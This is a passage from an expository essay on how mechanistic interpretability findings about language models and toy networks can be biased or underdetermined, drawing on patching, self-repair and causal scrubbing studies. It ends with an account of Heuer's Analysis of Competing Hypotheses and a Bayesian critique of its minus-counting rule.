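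To show this, Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third number in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine carrier. They calculate that patching 5 into 1 gives only 1.8 when the ignored part of its direction is removed. But the formula requires a vector of length 1, and removing that part makes the vector shorter. When its length is restored, the patch gives 5 again. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that restoring the length would strengthen their case, but it weakens it.) The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues warn that the labels in their toy example are somewhat artificial, since a rotated description of the same hidden numbers would swap them.

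Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss. The patch switched only 4.2% of answers on a task that the model gets right more than 90% of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. A fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%, even though the model's answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually send a signal together and that three contributions of this size would be enough to switch the answer.

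The two groups agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they switched about 4% of answers by intervening on the MLP layer and 70% by intervening on the residual stream. The groups disagree about which measurement counts, and that choice can protect a first hypothesis. A researcher who expected to find name order in the MLP layer could report the 46.7% as a success. The whole-layer patch, which takes very little compute, would have given them reason to doubt that conclusion.

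Wu and colleagues also found circularity in a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The procedure trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only force a particular answer, and researchers could detect this only by testing it on new facts.

### When the network compensates

An ablation can also fail to produce an effect we ought to see, as when the backup heads took over from the name movers. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from *dropout*, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) ablated attention layers in language models trained without dropout and found that other layers still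 compensated.

This is called *self-repair*, and it also occurs outside the Mary and John task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text across several families and sizes of model. They compared a head's *direct effect*, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token, with the change in that score when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5. If nothing compensates, replacing its output should lower the score by 0.5. If the score drops by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired the other 0.3.

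Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head than with it. So researchers cannot correct their ablation results by a fixed amount.

Part of the repair happens without any other head or layer changing its output. Before the unembedding step, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components affect the output more. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. They examined one head in the last layer of a small model, where rescaling was the only possible source of repair. Zero-ablating this head sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been helping. A researcher who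 saw only the ablation would have concluded that the head was harmful.

Self-repair can lead researchers to miss or dismiss evidence against a hypothesis. It can make a head that matters look irrelevant, which seems to confirm the view of a researcher who already thought it was. If a researcher believes that a head is essential, and ablating it hardly changes performance, that ought to count against the hypothesis, but they can attribute the result to self-repair.

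That excuse is sometimes correct. Wang and colleagues supported it by repeating their path patching after removing the name movers, which let them identify the heads that had taken over. When they looked at how those eight heads normally behave, four closely resembled name movers. The other four did not, and one of them seemed to copy the subject of a clause. A researcher who blames self-repair without looking for the parts responsible has a hypothesis that no ablation can refute.

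### What they call a component

Wang and colleagues named heads 10.7 and 11.10 "negative name movers" because these heads lower the scores of the names they attend to. It seemed odd that a model would contain heads that lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training loss when those predictions are wrong.

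McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open copy of the kind of web text GPT-2 was trained on, and found that its behaviour is not specific to names. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, because words that have appeared once often reappear. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". They call this *copy suppression*. In the Mary and John sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so the head suppresses it even though it is the right answer.

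They supported the new role with three kinds of evidence. They sampled predictions from the 5% of cases in which the head had the greatest effect, and 80% of those fitted their definition of copy suppression. They also examined the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. Finally, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions survived. That leaves almost a quarter unexplained, and they do not claim to know when the head suppresses strongly.

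The old name was accurate in that the head does lower the scores of names in those sentences, but it described the test sentences as much as the head. Researchers working on a different task, with repeated strings of random tokens, had described "anti-copying" heads that lower the score of the token that came next in the string's first occurrence. Head 10.7 scored higher than any other head in GPT-2 small on both behaviours. The two groups had given different names to what looks like one operation because they studied it with different prompts. McDougall and colleagues conclude more generally that a component can seem to run an algorithm for one task while doing something broader.

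Later evidence supports Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging better than it supports the name. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direct effect of head 10.7, GPT-2 small went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They still treat hedging as one of three possible reasons why such heads develop, because the change in confidence might be a side effect of suppressing indiscriminate copying.

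Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair that had puzzled Wang and colleagues. When they ablated the name movers, the model no longer strongly predicted "Mary", so the negative heads stopped lowering that name's score. This effect follows from copy suppression, but nobody could have predicted it from the name "negative name mover". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads.

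Names borrowed from earlier work can also mislead readers about a component's role. Wang and colleagues called one group in their circuit *induction heads* because the heads behaved like the induction heads that others had described, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. In the Mary and John task, however, these heads signal where the repeated name first appeared. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difference and say they did not investigate how the heads do this. A reader who sees only the label in a table will assume the heads have their original role.

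### Which rivals they leave untested

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as several countries each followed by its capital, without any change to their weights. This is called *in-context learning*. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) set out to show that induction heads play a major role in it, in large models as well as small ones. The idea is attractive because an induction head copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which looks like a simple form of learning from examples.

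A rival to the induction-head account appeared a year later. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) showed that averaging the outputs of certain heads over many prompts for one task produces a *function vector*, a compact representation of the task. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes the model perform the task without any useful examples. The paper also reported that some of the heads that mattered most looked like induction heads on prompts with examples but did not behave like them on repeated random tokens, which already cast some doubt on the older account.

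Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations directly in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on where it attends in a repeated string of random tokens, and a function-vector score. For the second score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer taught the task, pasted in the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much this helped the model find the right answer.

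The top 2% of heads on each score were mostly different, with no overlap in seven of the 12 models. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on tasks with examples fell more than when they ablated random heads, as the induction account predicts. The rival account predicts this larger fall too, because some of the ablated heads also carry function vectors.

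So they repeated the ablation but spared any head in the top 2% on the other score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did a great deal of harm. The result of the first ablation was about equally likely under both accounts (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so only the second ablation helped to decide between them.

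Yin and Steinhardt think earlier studies favoured induction heads mainly because of what was measured. The 2022 study measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is one sense of learning from context but isn't the same as learning a task from examples. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this older measure more than function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. Earlier researchers had also not separated the overlapping heads, and some had worked on very small models. In the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt tested, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

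The 2022 claim therefore survives in a narrower form. Induction heads may also matter during training. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads began with high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads combine induction with something else, but argue that this fits poorly with their finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does harm.

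Yin and Steinhardt's own comparison is not quite even. The induction score depends only on attention to random tokens, while the function-vector score already measures how much a head helps on prompts with examples. Removing heads chosen by the function-vector score is likely to hurt performance on such prompts, and keeping them makes any other group look less important when it is removed. They guarded against the simplest form of this circularity by scoring heads on 26 tasks and measuring the damage on 19 others, but the function-vector score still has the advantage of being closer to the outcome being measured.

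### Researchers' own accounts

Interpretability researchers know that they can fool themselves, and some look for evidence against their own findings. Makelov and colleagues write that in their field "it is difficult to be rigorous and easy to mislead yourself". Yin and Steinhardt warn that correlated mechanisms can produce "illusory explanations". Wang and colleagues opened their 2022 paper with a similar caution, then published the search that broke their own circuit and a list of checks they had not had time to do. Arthur Conmy co-wrote both that paper and the one that replaced "negative name mover" with copy suppression.

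Other critics are more concerned with what papers leave out. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers often report a good score, such as high faithfulness, as though it established the cause of a behaviour. The score supports that conclusion only under certain assumptions. One is that patching doesn't open a dormant path. Wang and colleagues never stated this assumption, and Makelov and colleagues later showed that it could fail.

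Lin and Liu checked ten papers and judged that five used a score in this way without stating the assumptions separately, while three did so in part. The two that did state them separately were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves, and a single person classified them, so the figures do not measure how common the practice is.

In a larger check, two people read only the titles and abstracts of 30 papers. Neither found a paper with a section devoted to its assumptions, though an abstract is a poor place to look for one. Under the stricter of two counting rules, 19 papers used a score as a substitute for the assumptions. This was least common in work on activation patching (2 of 7 papers), and Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching have made researchers there more careful.

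## When several mechanisms fit the same results

Underdetermination occurs when two or more explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. Even a researcher with no favourite can't say which is right, because every result so far has a likelihood ratio of 1. Weighing the results more fairly will not help.

Bias and underdetermination can both lead a researcher to publish one role for a model component when the evidence also fits others. The two problems need different remedies, because a biased researcher may never run an available test that would settle the question, while even an unbiased researcher may have no such test.

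Whether a decisive test exists depends on which tests are permitted. Say one program sorts lists by merge sort (sort each half, then merge the halves) and another by quicksort (separate the items smaller than some chosen item from the larger ones, and repeat). Someone who can only enter lists and read the results will never tell the programs apart, but someone who can pause them and look at a half-sorted list can do it easily. Some rival explanations predict the same observations in every experiment. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the physical world in terms of different basic quantities.

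Interpretability researchers can read and change every number in a network. Small networks trained on mathematical tasks are a good place to check whether this access lets them rule out most rival explanations, because researchers can try every possible input and they understand the task completely.

### Three accounts of one small network

Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways. Doing one rearrangement, or *permutation*, after another is equivalent to a single permutation, which a network can learn to predict from the original two. In the usual set-up, which *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes, the network trains on a random 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. The 8,640 test pairs combine the same permutations in new ways, so a network that gets them right must have learned the rule.

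These networks have one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the first input, *a*, to a number that depends on the second, *b*. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, an operation called ReLU. The output layer turns the neurons' outputs into a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. One can assign a matrix to every permutation in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Mathematicians call such an assignment a *representation*. The simplest useful one, the sign representation, gives +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The *standard* representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. On this account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in the hidden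 layer, and scores each candidate answer c by

score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. It is largest for the identity matrix, which the product equals when c is the right answer.

The evidence looked strong. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, this formula, applied to the sign and standard representations, explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The numbers stored for each input lay almost entirely in the 17 dimensions, out of a possible 120, that those two representations span. When they removed the part of the hidden activity that matched the standard matrix of the combined permutation, the network did worse than random guessing.

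Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. Apart from the one-number sign representation, they found no evidence that the network stored matrices or multiplied them. They argued that it works with *cosets*, which are equal-sized blocks of permutations. For example, the 120 permutations divide into five blocks of 24 according to where they send object 1.

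If doing *b* and then *a* sends object 1 to place 5, then *b* sends object 1 to some place *k*, and *a* sends whatever is at *k* to place 5. A neuron can assign *b* the number 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where *b* sends object 1. It can assign *a* the opposite number, depending on which place *a* sends to place 5. The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match, so if the neuron fires, object 1 does not end up in place 5. Checking all 25 pairs of object and place identifies the answer without any matrix multiplication.

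Most of the earlier evidence fits this account too.

| Finding | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Scores follow the trace formula | Predicts it | Also predicts it, because the number of cosets two permutations share correlates with the trace |
| Stored numbers lie in the space of a few representations | Predicts it | Also predicts it, because numbers that are constant on certain cosets lie there |
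| Removing those parts ruins performance | Predicts it | Also predicts it |
| A neuron's stored numbers are nearly constant within each coset | Doesn't predict it | Predicts it |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights | Doesn't predict it | Predicts it |

Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on permutations of five or six objects and found the pattern in the fourth row in the vast majority of neurons, where the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. Anyone could have seen this in the original network, but people who accepted the matrix account had no reason to look. So nobody could tell the two accounts apart from the evidence until somebody examined the neurons in a different way.

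Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but that neither had explained how the neurons work together. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Wu who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) The standard matrices shuffle five evenly spaced vectors just as the permutations shuffle five objects. Each neuron gets its numbers from a pair of these vectors, and a complete circuit needs at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. These numbers come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and are also constant on cosets, as in the coset account.

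Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one whose matrices are also 4 × 4. Neither size nor efficiency had explained this, but the third account does. The smallest set of vectors that the other representation shuffles has ten members, so its circuit needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also showed that some of the evidence for the coset account was weaker than it had seemed. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks in several ways and found the effects they expected. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues made the same alterations to networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, that task has no useful cosets, so the coset account cannot be true of those networks.

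| Alteration | Accuracy on permutations of five objects | Accuracy on addition with remainder 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the stored numbers for *a* and *b* | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one set of numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
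| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every effect has the same direction in both columns. Stander and colleagues had listed the improvement from the absolute value, which also shows up as a lower loss, among the findings that the matrix account could not explain. That improvement is not specific to cosets either. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them did little to support it.

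As a stricter test, Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input. The guarantee allows for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out. Across 100 networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, and they note that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, since the program's assumptions may be needlessly pessimistic. But all 100 networks showed both of the patterns that the earlier groups had reported, so those patterns alone could not have revealed that half of the networks were doing something different.

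### Clocks and pizzas

A similar dispute concerns modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count restarts after 12. Networks trained on it usually place the numbers around circles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had reported that a network then adds the two numbers' angles, like turning the hand of a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described another method, in which the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint's direction from the centre gives the answer, much as the position of a piece of pepperoni shows which slice of pizza it is on.

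If *w* is the angle between neighbouring multiples on the circle, the two methods score a candidate answer c as follows:

clock: score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are normally highest when *c* is the right answer. But the pizza score also depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, because the midpoint moves towards the centre as the numbers move apart. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are different. A network that uses this method needs several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

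Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference in networks they trained to add modulo 59. In one network with fixed attention, they isolated one circle at a time and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who hadn't considered the pizza formula might have taken 75% as decent support for the clock formula.

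They also measured how little the right answer's score depends on *a* − *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. They concluded that the second network was a clock.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one classed as a clock and the other as a pizza, and disagreed that they used different methods. They grouped the neurons that respond to the same circle and studied each group's input as a whole. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions and formed a filled disc, as the midpoints of the pizza method do, whereas the clock method should give a ring. The neurons in both were also most active when *a* and *b* were close together, which Zhong and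 colleagues had treated as the distinguishing sign of the pizza method.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. They also prove that it cannot arise if each neuron's input is the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* whose phases follow the same distribution. Their result is good evidence that the first-layer neurons in the two networks receive the same kind of information. But the earlier measurement still holds, and the two networks differ greatly in how much their final scores depend on *a* − *b*.

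Even under the pizza account, several mechanisms could produce the hidden layer's outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues established what the layer does by listing its outputs for every possible input, without working out how the layer produces them.

### Counting the explanations

In those disputes, researchers compared only the explanations they had thought of. Méloux and colleagues tried to count all the possible explanations, in networks small enough for a computer to search. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logical operations produce XOR, such as "A or B, and not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Their search found 56 such formulas of limited depth.

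More than one description can fit everything a neuron does. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only activity above 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and searched it in two ways:

- They listed every possible circuit and kept those that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. There were 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.
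- They started from two of the formulas and looked for neurons whose activity matched the intermediate steps, so that changing a step in the formula and changing the matching neurons always had the same effect on the output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700 (leaving out networks where the search found none). No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four operations.

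These counts need some caution because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a description has very few chances to fail. Many of the explanations also differ only in where they locate a step. Language models face far more varied inputs, which may rule out more rival explanations but may not rule out all of them. When Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

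A better experiment can sometimes rule out some of the candidate mechanisms. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which several circuits scored equally well on tests of whether they were sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Patching the rest of the network instead of the circuit then showed that one was clearly better than the others. But this only identified which neurons were in the circuit, and several ways of connecting them still got the same scores on every test.

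### Matches that come too easily

Méloux and colleagues matched logical values to simple ranges of activity, but researchers can also look for more complicated mappings between a network and an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm for its task.

Suppose the four inputs to the XOR network produce four different patterns of activity in a hidden layer. A mapping can list the four patterns and assign each one whatever values the algorithm's intermediate steps should have for that input. The researcher then credits the network with computing values that the list supplied.

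Interventions don't necessarily expose the trick. An experimenter might set "A or B" and "not both" to 0 at the same time, which no real input would do. The algorithm then outputs 0, so the mapping needs an unused pattern of activity that makes the later layers output 0 too. The proof therefore assumes that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and that the later layers can produce every output from activity that no real input causes. Ordinary networks can plausibly meet both conditions. Sutter and colleagues found perfect matches between an algorithm for the Mary and John task and untrained language models, which have random weights and cannot do the task.

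Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings, as distributed alignment search does when it looks for a direction. A good match is then evidence for the proposed mechanism, but only if networks store the relevant information linearly.

*Causal scrubbing*, a test that Redwood Research uses, has a different weakness. The researcher states what each part of a network computes. A program then takes a part's activity on one input and replaces it with the part's activity on another input, chosen so that the part would compute the same thing on both if the hypothesis were right. In that case, the network should perform as well as before.

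Suppose the hypothesis is that some part of a network sorts lists. To test it, a researcher can replace the part's activity on the list 3, 1, 2 with its activity on 2, 3, 1, since both become 1, 2, 3 when sorted. The part's output stays the same whether it uses merge sort or quicksort, so the hypothesis passes either way, and a researcher who had merge sort in mind may think the test confirmed merge sort. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* uses sorting to explain this problem and then demonstrates it on a small program. A correct description of the program and one that misdescribed its inner steps both got an error of 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels.

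More specific hypotheses are easier to reject. In another experiment from the same article, a program added four digits in a certain order, and the hypotheses specified which partial sums it computed. Causal scrubbing gave worse scores to hypotheses with the wrong partial sums. It could not reject a hypothesis that only swapped the first two digits, because 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 give the same partial sum.

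### Whether there has to be one explanation

Some researchers reply that several explanations can be right at once, because they describe a network at different levels. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), for example, argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders, and differ only in the details. If so, whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the comparison includes.

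This reply works less well for the permutation networks. The patterns that the first two groups saw in the neurons were compatible, but their accounts conflict on whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices. The reply doesn't help with the XOR counts at all, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

They also consider the more practical reply that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what a network will do and lets people control it. That may be all an engineer needs while the inputs stay familiar. But two mechanisms that agree on every test input can behave very differently on new ones. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that we should therefore trust a network no more than we would if it used the most malicious mechanism that fits the interpretation.

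Lin and Liu would let authors keep making causal claims but require them to say what the claims depend on. Their proposal, from May 2026, borrows a custom from economics, where a paper that claims one thing causes another is expected to state the assumptions behind the claim. An interpretability paper would have to:

1. say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
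3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what would be left of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

For the Mary and John circuit, the list would include the assumption that the circuit contains every path that matters.

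Lin and Liu's audit of published papers suggests that such a rule would be hard to enforce. Of the ten papers they checked in full, none contained a test that could have refuted its assumptions, though three contained a partial check. The two readers of the 30 abstracts agreed only 57% of the time on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that authors need to be clearer. They accept that the new sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to watch for it.

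The proposal would make it easier to see where a claim might fail. But it would require authors to list their assumptions, not the other mechanisms that would explain their results. Chughtai and colleagues could probably have met all five requirements without thinking of cosets.

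## How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the analyst lists the rival explanations before judging any of them, then compares each piece of evidence with every explanation. Lin and Liu's proposal leaves out the first step, listing the rivals.

### From geology to the CIA

The idea is more than a century old. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin (1890) warned that scientists develop a "parental affection" for a favourite theory. He thought calling the theory provisional and proceeding slowly was not enough, because a slow investigation can still be one-sided. His remedy was to develop several hypotheses at once, so that the investigator is the parent of them all.

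In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt built on this in his essay "Strong Inference". He told scientists to list alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it, and repeat with the survivors. Intelligence analysts can rarely run such experiments. They have to work with whatever reports reach them, some of which may be lies.

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, adapted the approach to intelligence analysis. He had joined the CIA in 1951 and worked in operations for 24 years before moving to analysis. Jack Davis, a former CIA officer who wrote the book's introduction, traces Heuer's interest in method partly to the case of Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States. CIA officers disagreed bitterly about whether Nosenko was a genuine defector or a KGB plant sent to mislead them. Heuer (2007),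 in *The Future of “Alternative Analysis”*, recalled that he originally developed ACH for analysing deception. A convincing false defector does most of what a real one would do, so most of the evidence fits both hypotheses.

### The habit Heuer wanted to break

Heuer thought, from his own experience and from talking to colleagues, that most analysts were *satisficing*, meaning they settled for the first answer that seemed good enough. An analyst picks the hypothesis that seems most likely, sorts the data by whether they support it, and accepts it if the fit is reasonable. Analysts who work this way tend to miss information they weren't looking for and may never think of the right answer. They also count evidence in favour of their hypothesis without noticing that it fits the alternatives equally well.

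Collecting more information does not necessarily help. Heuer cites research in which doctors who relied mainly on thorough data collection diagnosed patients less accurately than those who used other strategies, such as forming and testing hypotheses.

His main example of the failure is India's nuclear test of 1998. Shortly before the test, US intelligence agencies had reported no sign that India would test soon. The analysts had assumed that they would see any preparations, as they had in 1995–96, when American pressure made India cancel a test. But that episode gave India a reason to hide its preparations next time. Analysts would see nothing whether India was hiding its preparations successfully or no test was coming.

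Heuer argues that an analyst using ACH would certainly have listed a concealed test among the hypotheses and would have found it hard to rule out. That is easier to say in hindsight, when the correct hypothesis is known. Still, he draws a useful rule from the case. Before writing "there is no evidence that" something is happening, analysts should ask whether they would expect to see evidence if it were.

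### The eight steps

The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the procedure:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who have different backgrounds. Keep any hypothesis that merely lacks support, and drop one only if there is evidence against it.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
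3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Fill it in row by row, asking how well each item fits every hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to choose between them.
5. Read down the columns and try to reject hypotheses.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and consider what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
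7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones you rejected.
8. Say in advance which future events would change your mind.

Heuer considers step 3 the most important because it reverses how people usually work, which is to take one hypothesis and go through the evidence for it. In the matrix, they take one item of evidence and compare it with every hypothesis. Most people cannot keep track of so many comparisons in their heads. Step 8 makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome later event.

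Heuer illustrates the matrix with the question of whether Iraq would retaliate for the United States' 1993 bombing of its intelligence headquarters. He invented the evidence and the ratings. A plus means that an item of evidence is consistent with a hypothesis, a minus means that it is inconsistent, and a double minus means that it is a very strong argument against the hypothesis.

| Evidence or assumption | No retaliation | Minor terrorist attacks | Major terrorist attack |
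|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein says in public that Iraq will not retaliate | + | + | + |
| Iraq began no terrorist offensive during the 1991 Gulf War | + | + | − |
| Iraq would not want to provoke another US attack | + | + | − |
| Iraqi radio broadcasts to agents become longer or more frequent | − | + | + |
| Iraq tells its embassies to take extra security precautions | − | + | + |
| Saddam would lose too much face if he did nothing | −− | + | + |

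The first row is not diagnostic, because Saddam might make that statement whatever he was planning. The analyst can remove it without changing the ranking. But an item that fits every current hypothesis might not fit one added later. Heuer tells analysts to keep a separate record of what they remove, and they would need to go back to it whenever the list of hypotheses changes.

The columns show four minuses against no retaliation, none against minor attacks and two against a major attack, so minor attacks rank first. Step 6 draws attention to the last row, which is only an assumption about Saddam's pride. Without it, no retaliation would have two minuses, the same as a major attack.

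### Why minuses count for more

Heuer ranks hypotheses by the evidence against them because evidence for a reasonable hypothesis is easy to find. Another hypothesis may explain that evidence too, however much of it there is. But a single piece of evidence that clearly contradicts a hypothesis may be enough to reject it.

Bayes' rule supports this argument in the extreme case. If a hypothesis makes an observed result impossible, its probability drops to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. A result can prove a hypothesis only if every alternative makes that result impossible. But most evidence is just more probable under one hypothesis than another, and it raises the odds of the first against the second by the same factor that it lowers the odds of the second against the first.

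Heuer's preference for the hypothesis with the fewest minuses makes no difference when every cell in the matrix holds a single plus or minus, because that hypothesis must also have the most pluses. It matters when some cells are neutral or some ratings are stronger than others. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a five-point version that allows both. Analysts rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), with 0 for neutral or irrelevant items, and add up only the negative ratings.

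This version became widespread after the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people blamed confirmation bias for the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (Dhami et al., 2019). In 2004 Congress required American intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, and a 2009 government manual included ACH among nine such techniques. The agencies adopted ACH with little evidence from trials.

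### An example in which the count is wrong

Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, start out equally probable, and an analyst has three results that are independent of one another under each hypothesis. The probabilities are invented.

| Result | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true | Inconsistent with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.6 | A |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | B |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | B |

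If the analyst marks every probability below 0.5 as inconsistent, A gets one mark and B gets two, so A seems more likely. If the analyst instead rates A's 0.02 "highly inconsistent", which counts as two marks, the hypotheses tie.

To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply the probabilities in each column:

A: 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0072

B: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096

probability of B = 0.096 / (0.0072 + 0.096) = 93%

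Result 1 is 30 times as probable under B as under A, while the other two results are each only 1.5 times as probable under A as under B. It would take more than eight results as weak as those two to balance Result 1, so counting Result 1 twice is far from enough to correct the error.

Counting minuses identifies the most probable hypothesis under some conditions. Suppose each item of evidence has a probability of 0.8 under a hypothesis it is consistent with and 0.2 under one it is inconsistent with. Each minus then makes a hypothesis four times less likely than a plus would have. If the hypotheses also start out equally probable and the items are independent, the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is the most probable. Real evidence seldom meets all these conditions, which is why the logic of ACH has many critics.

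### Objections and replies

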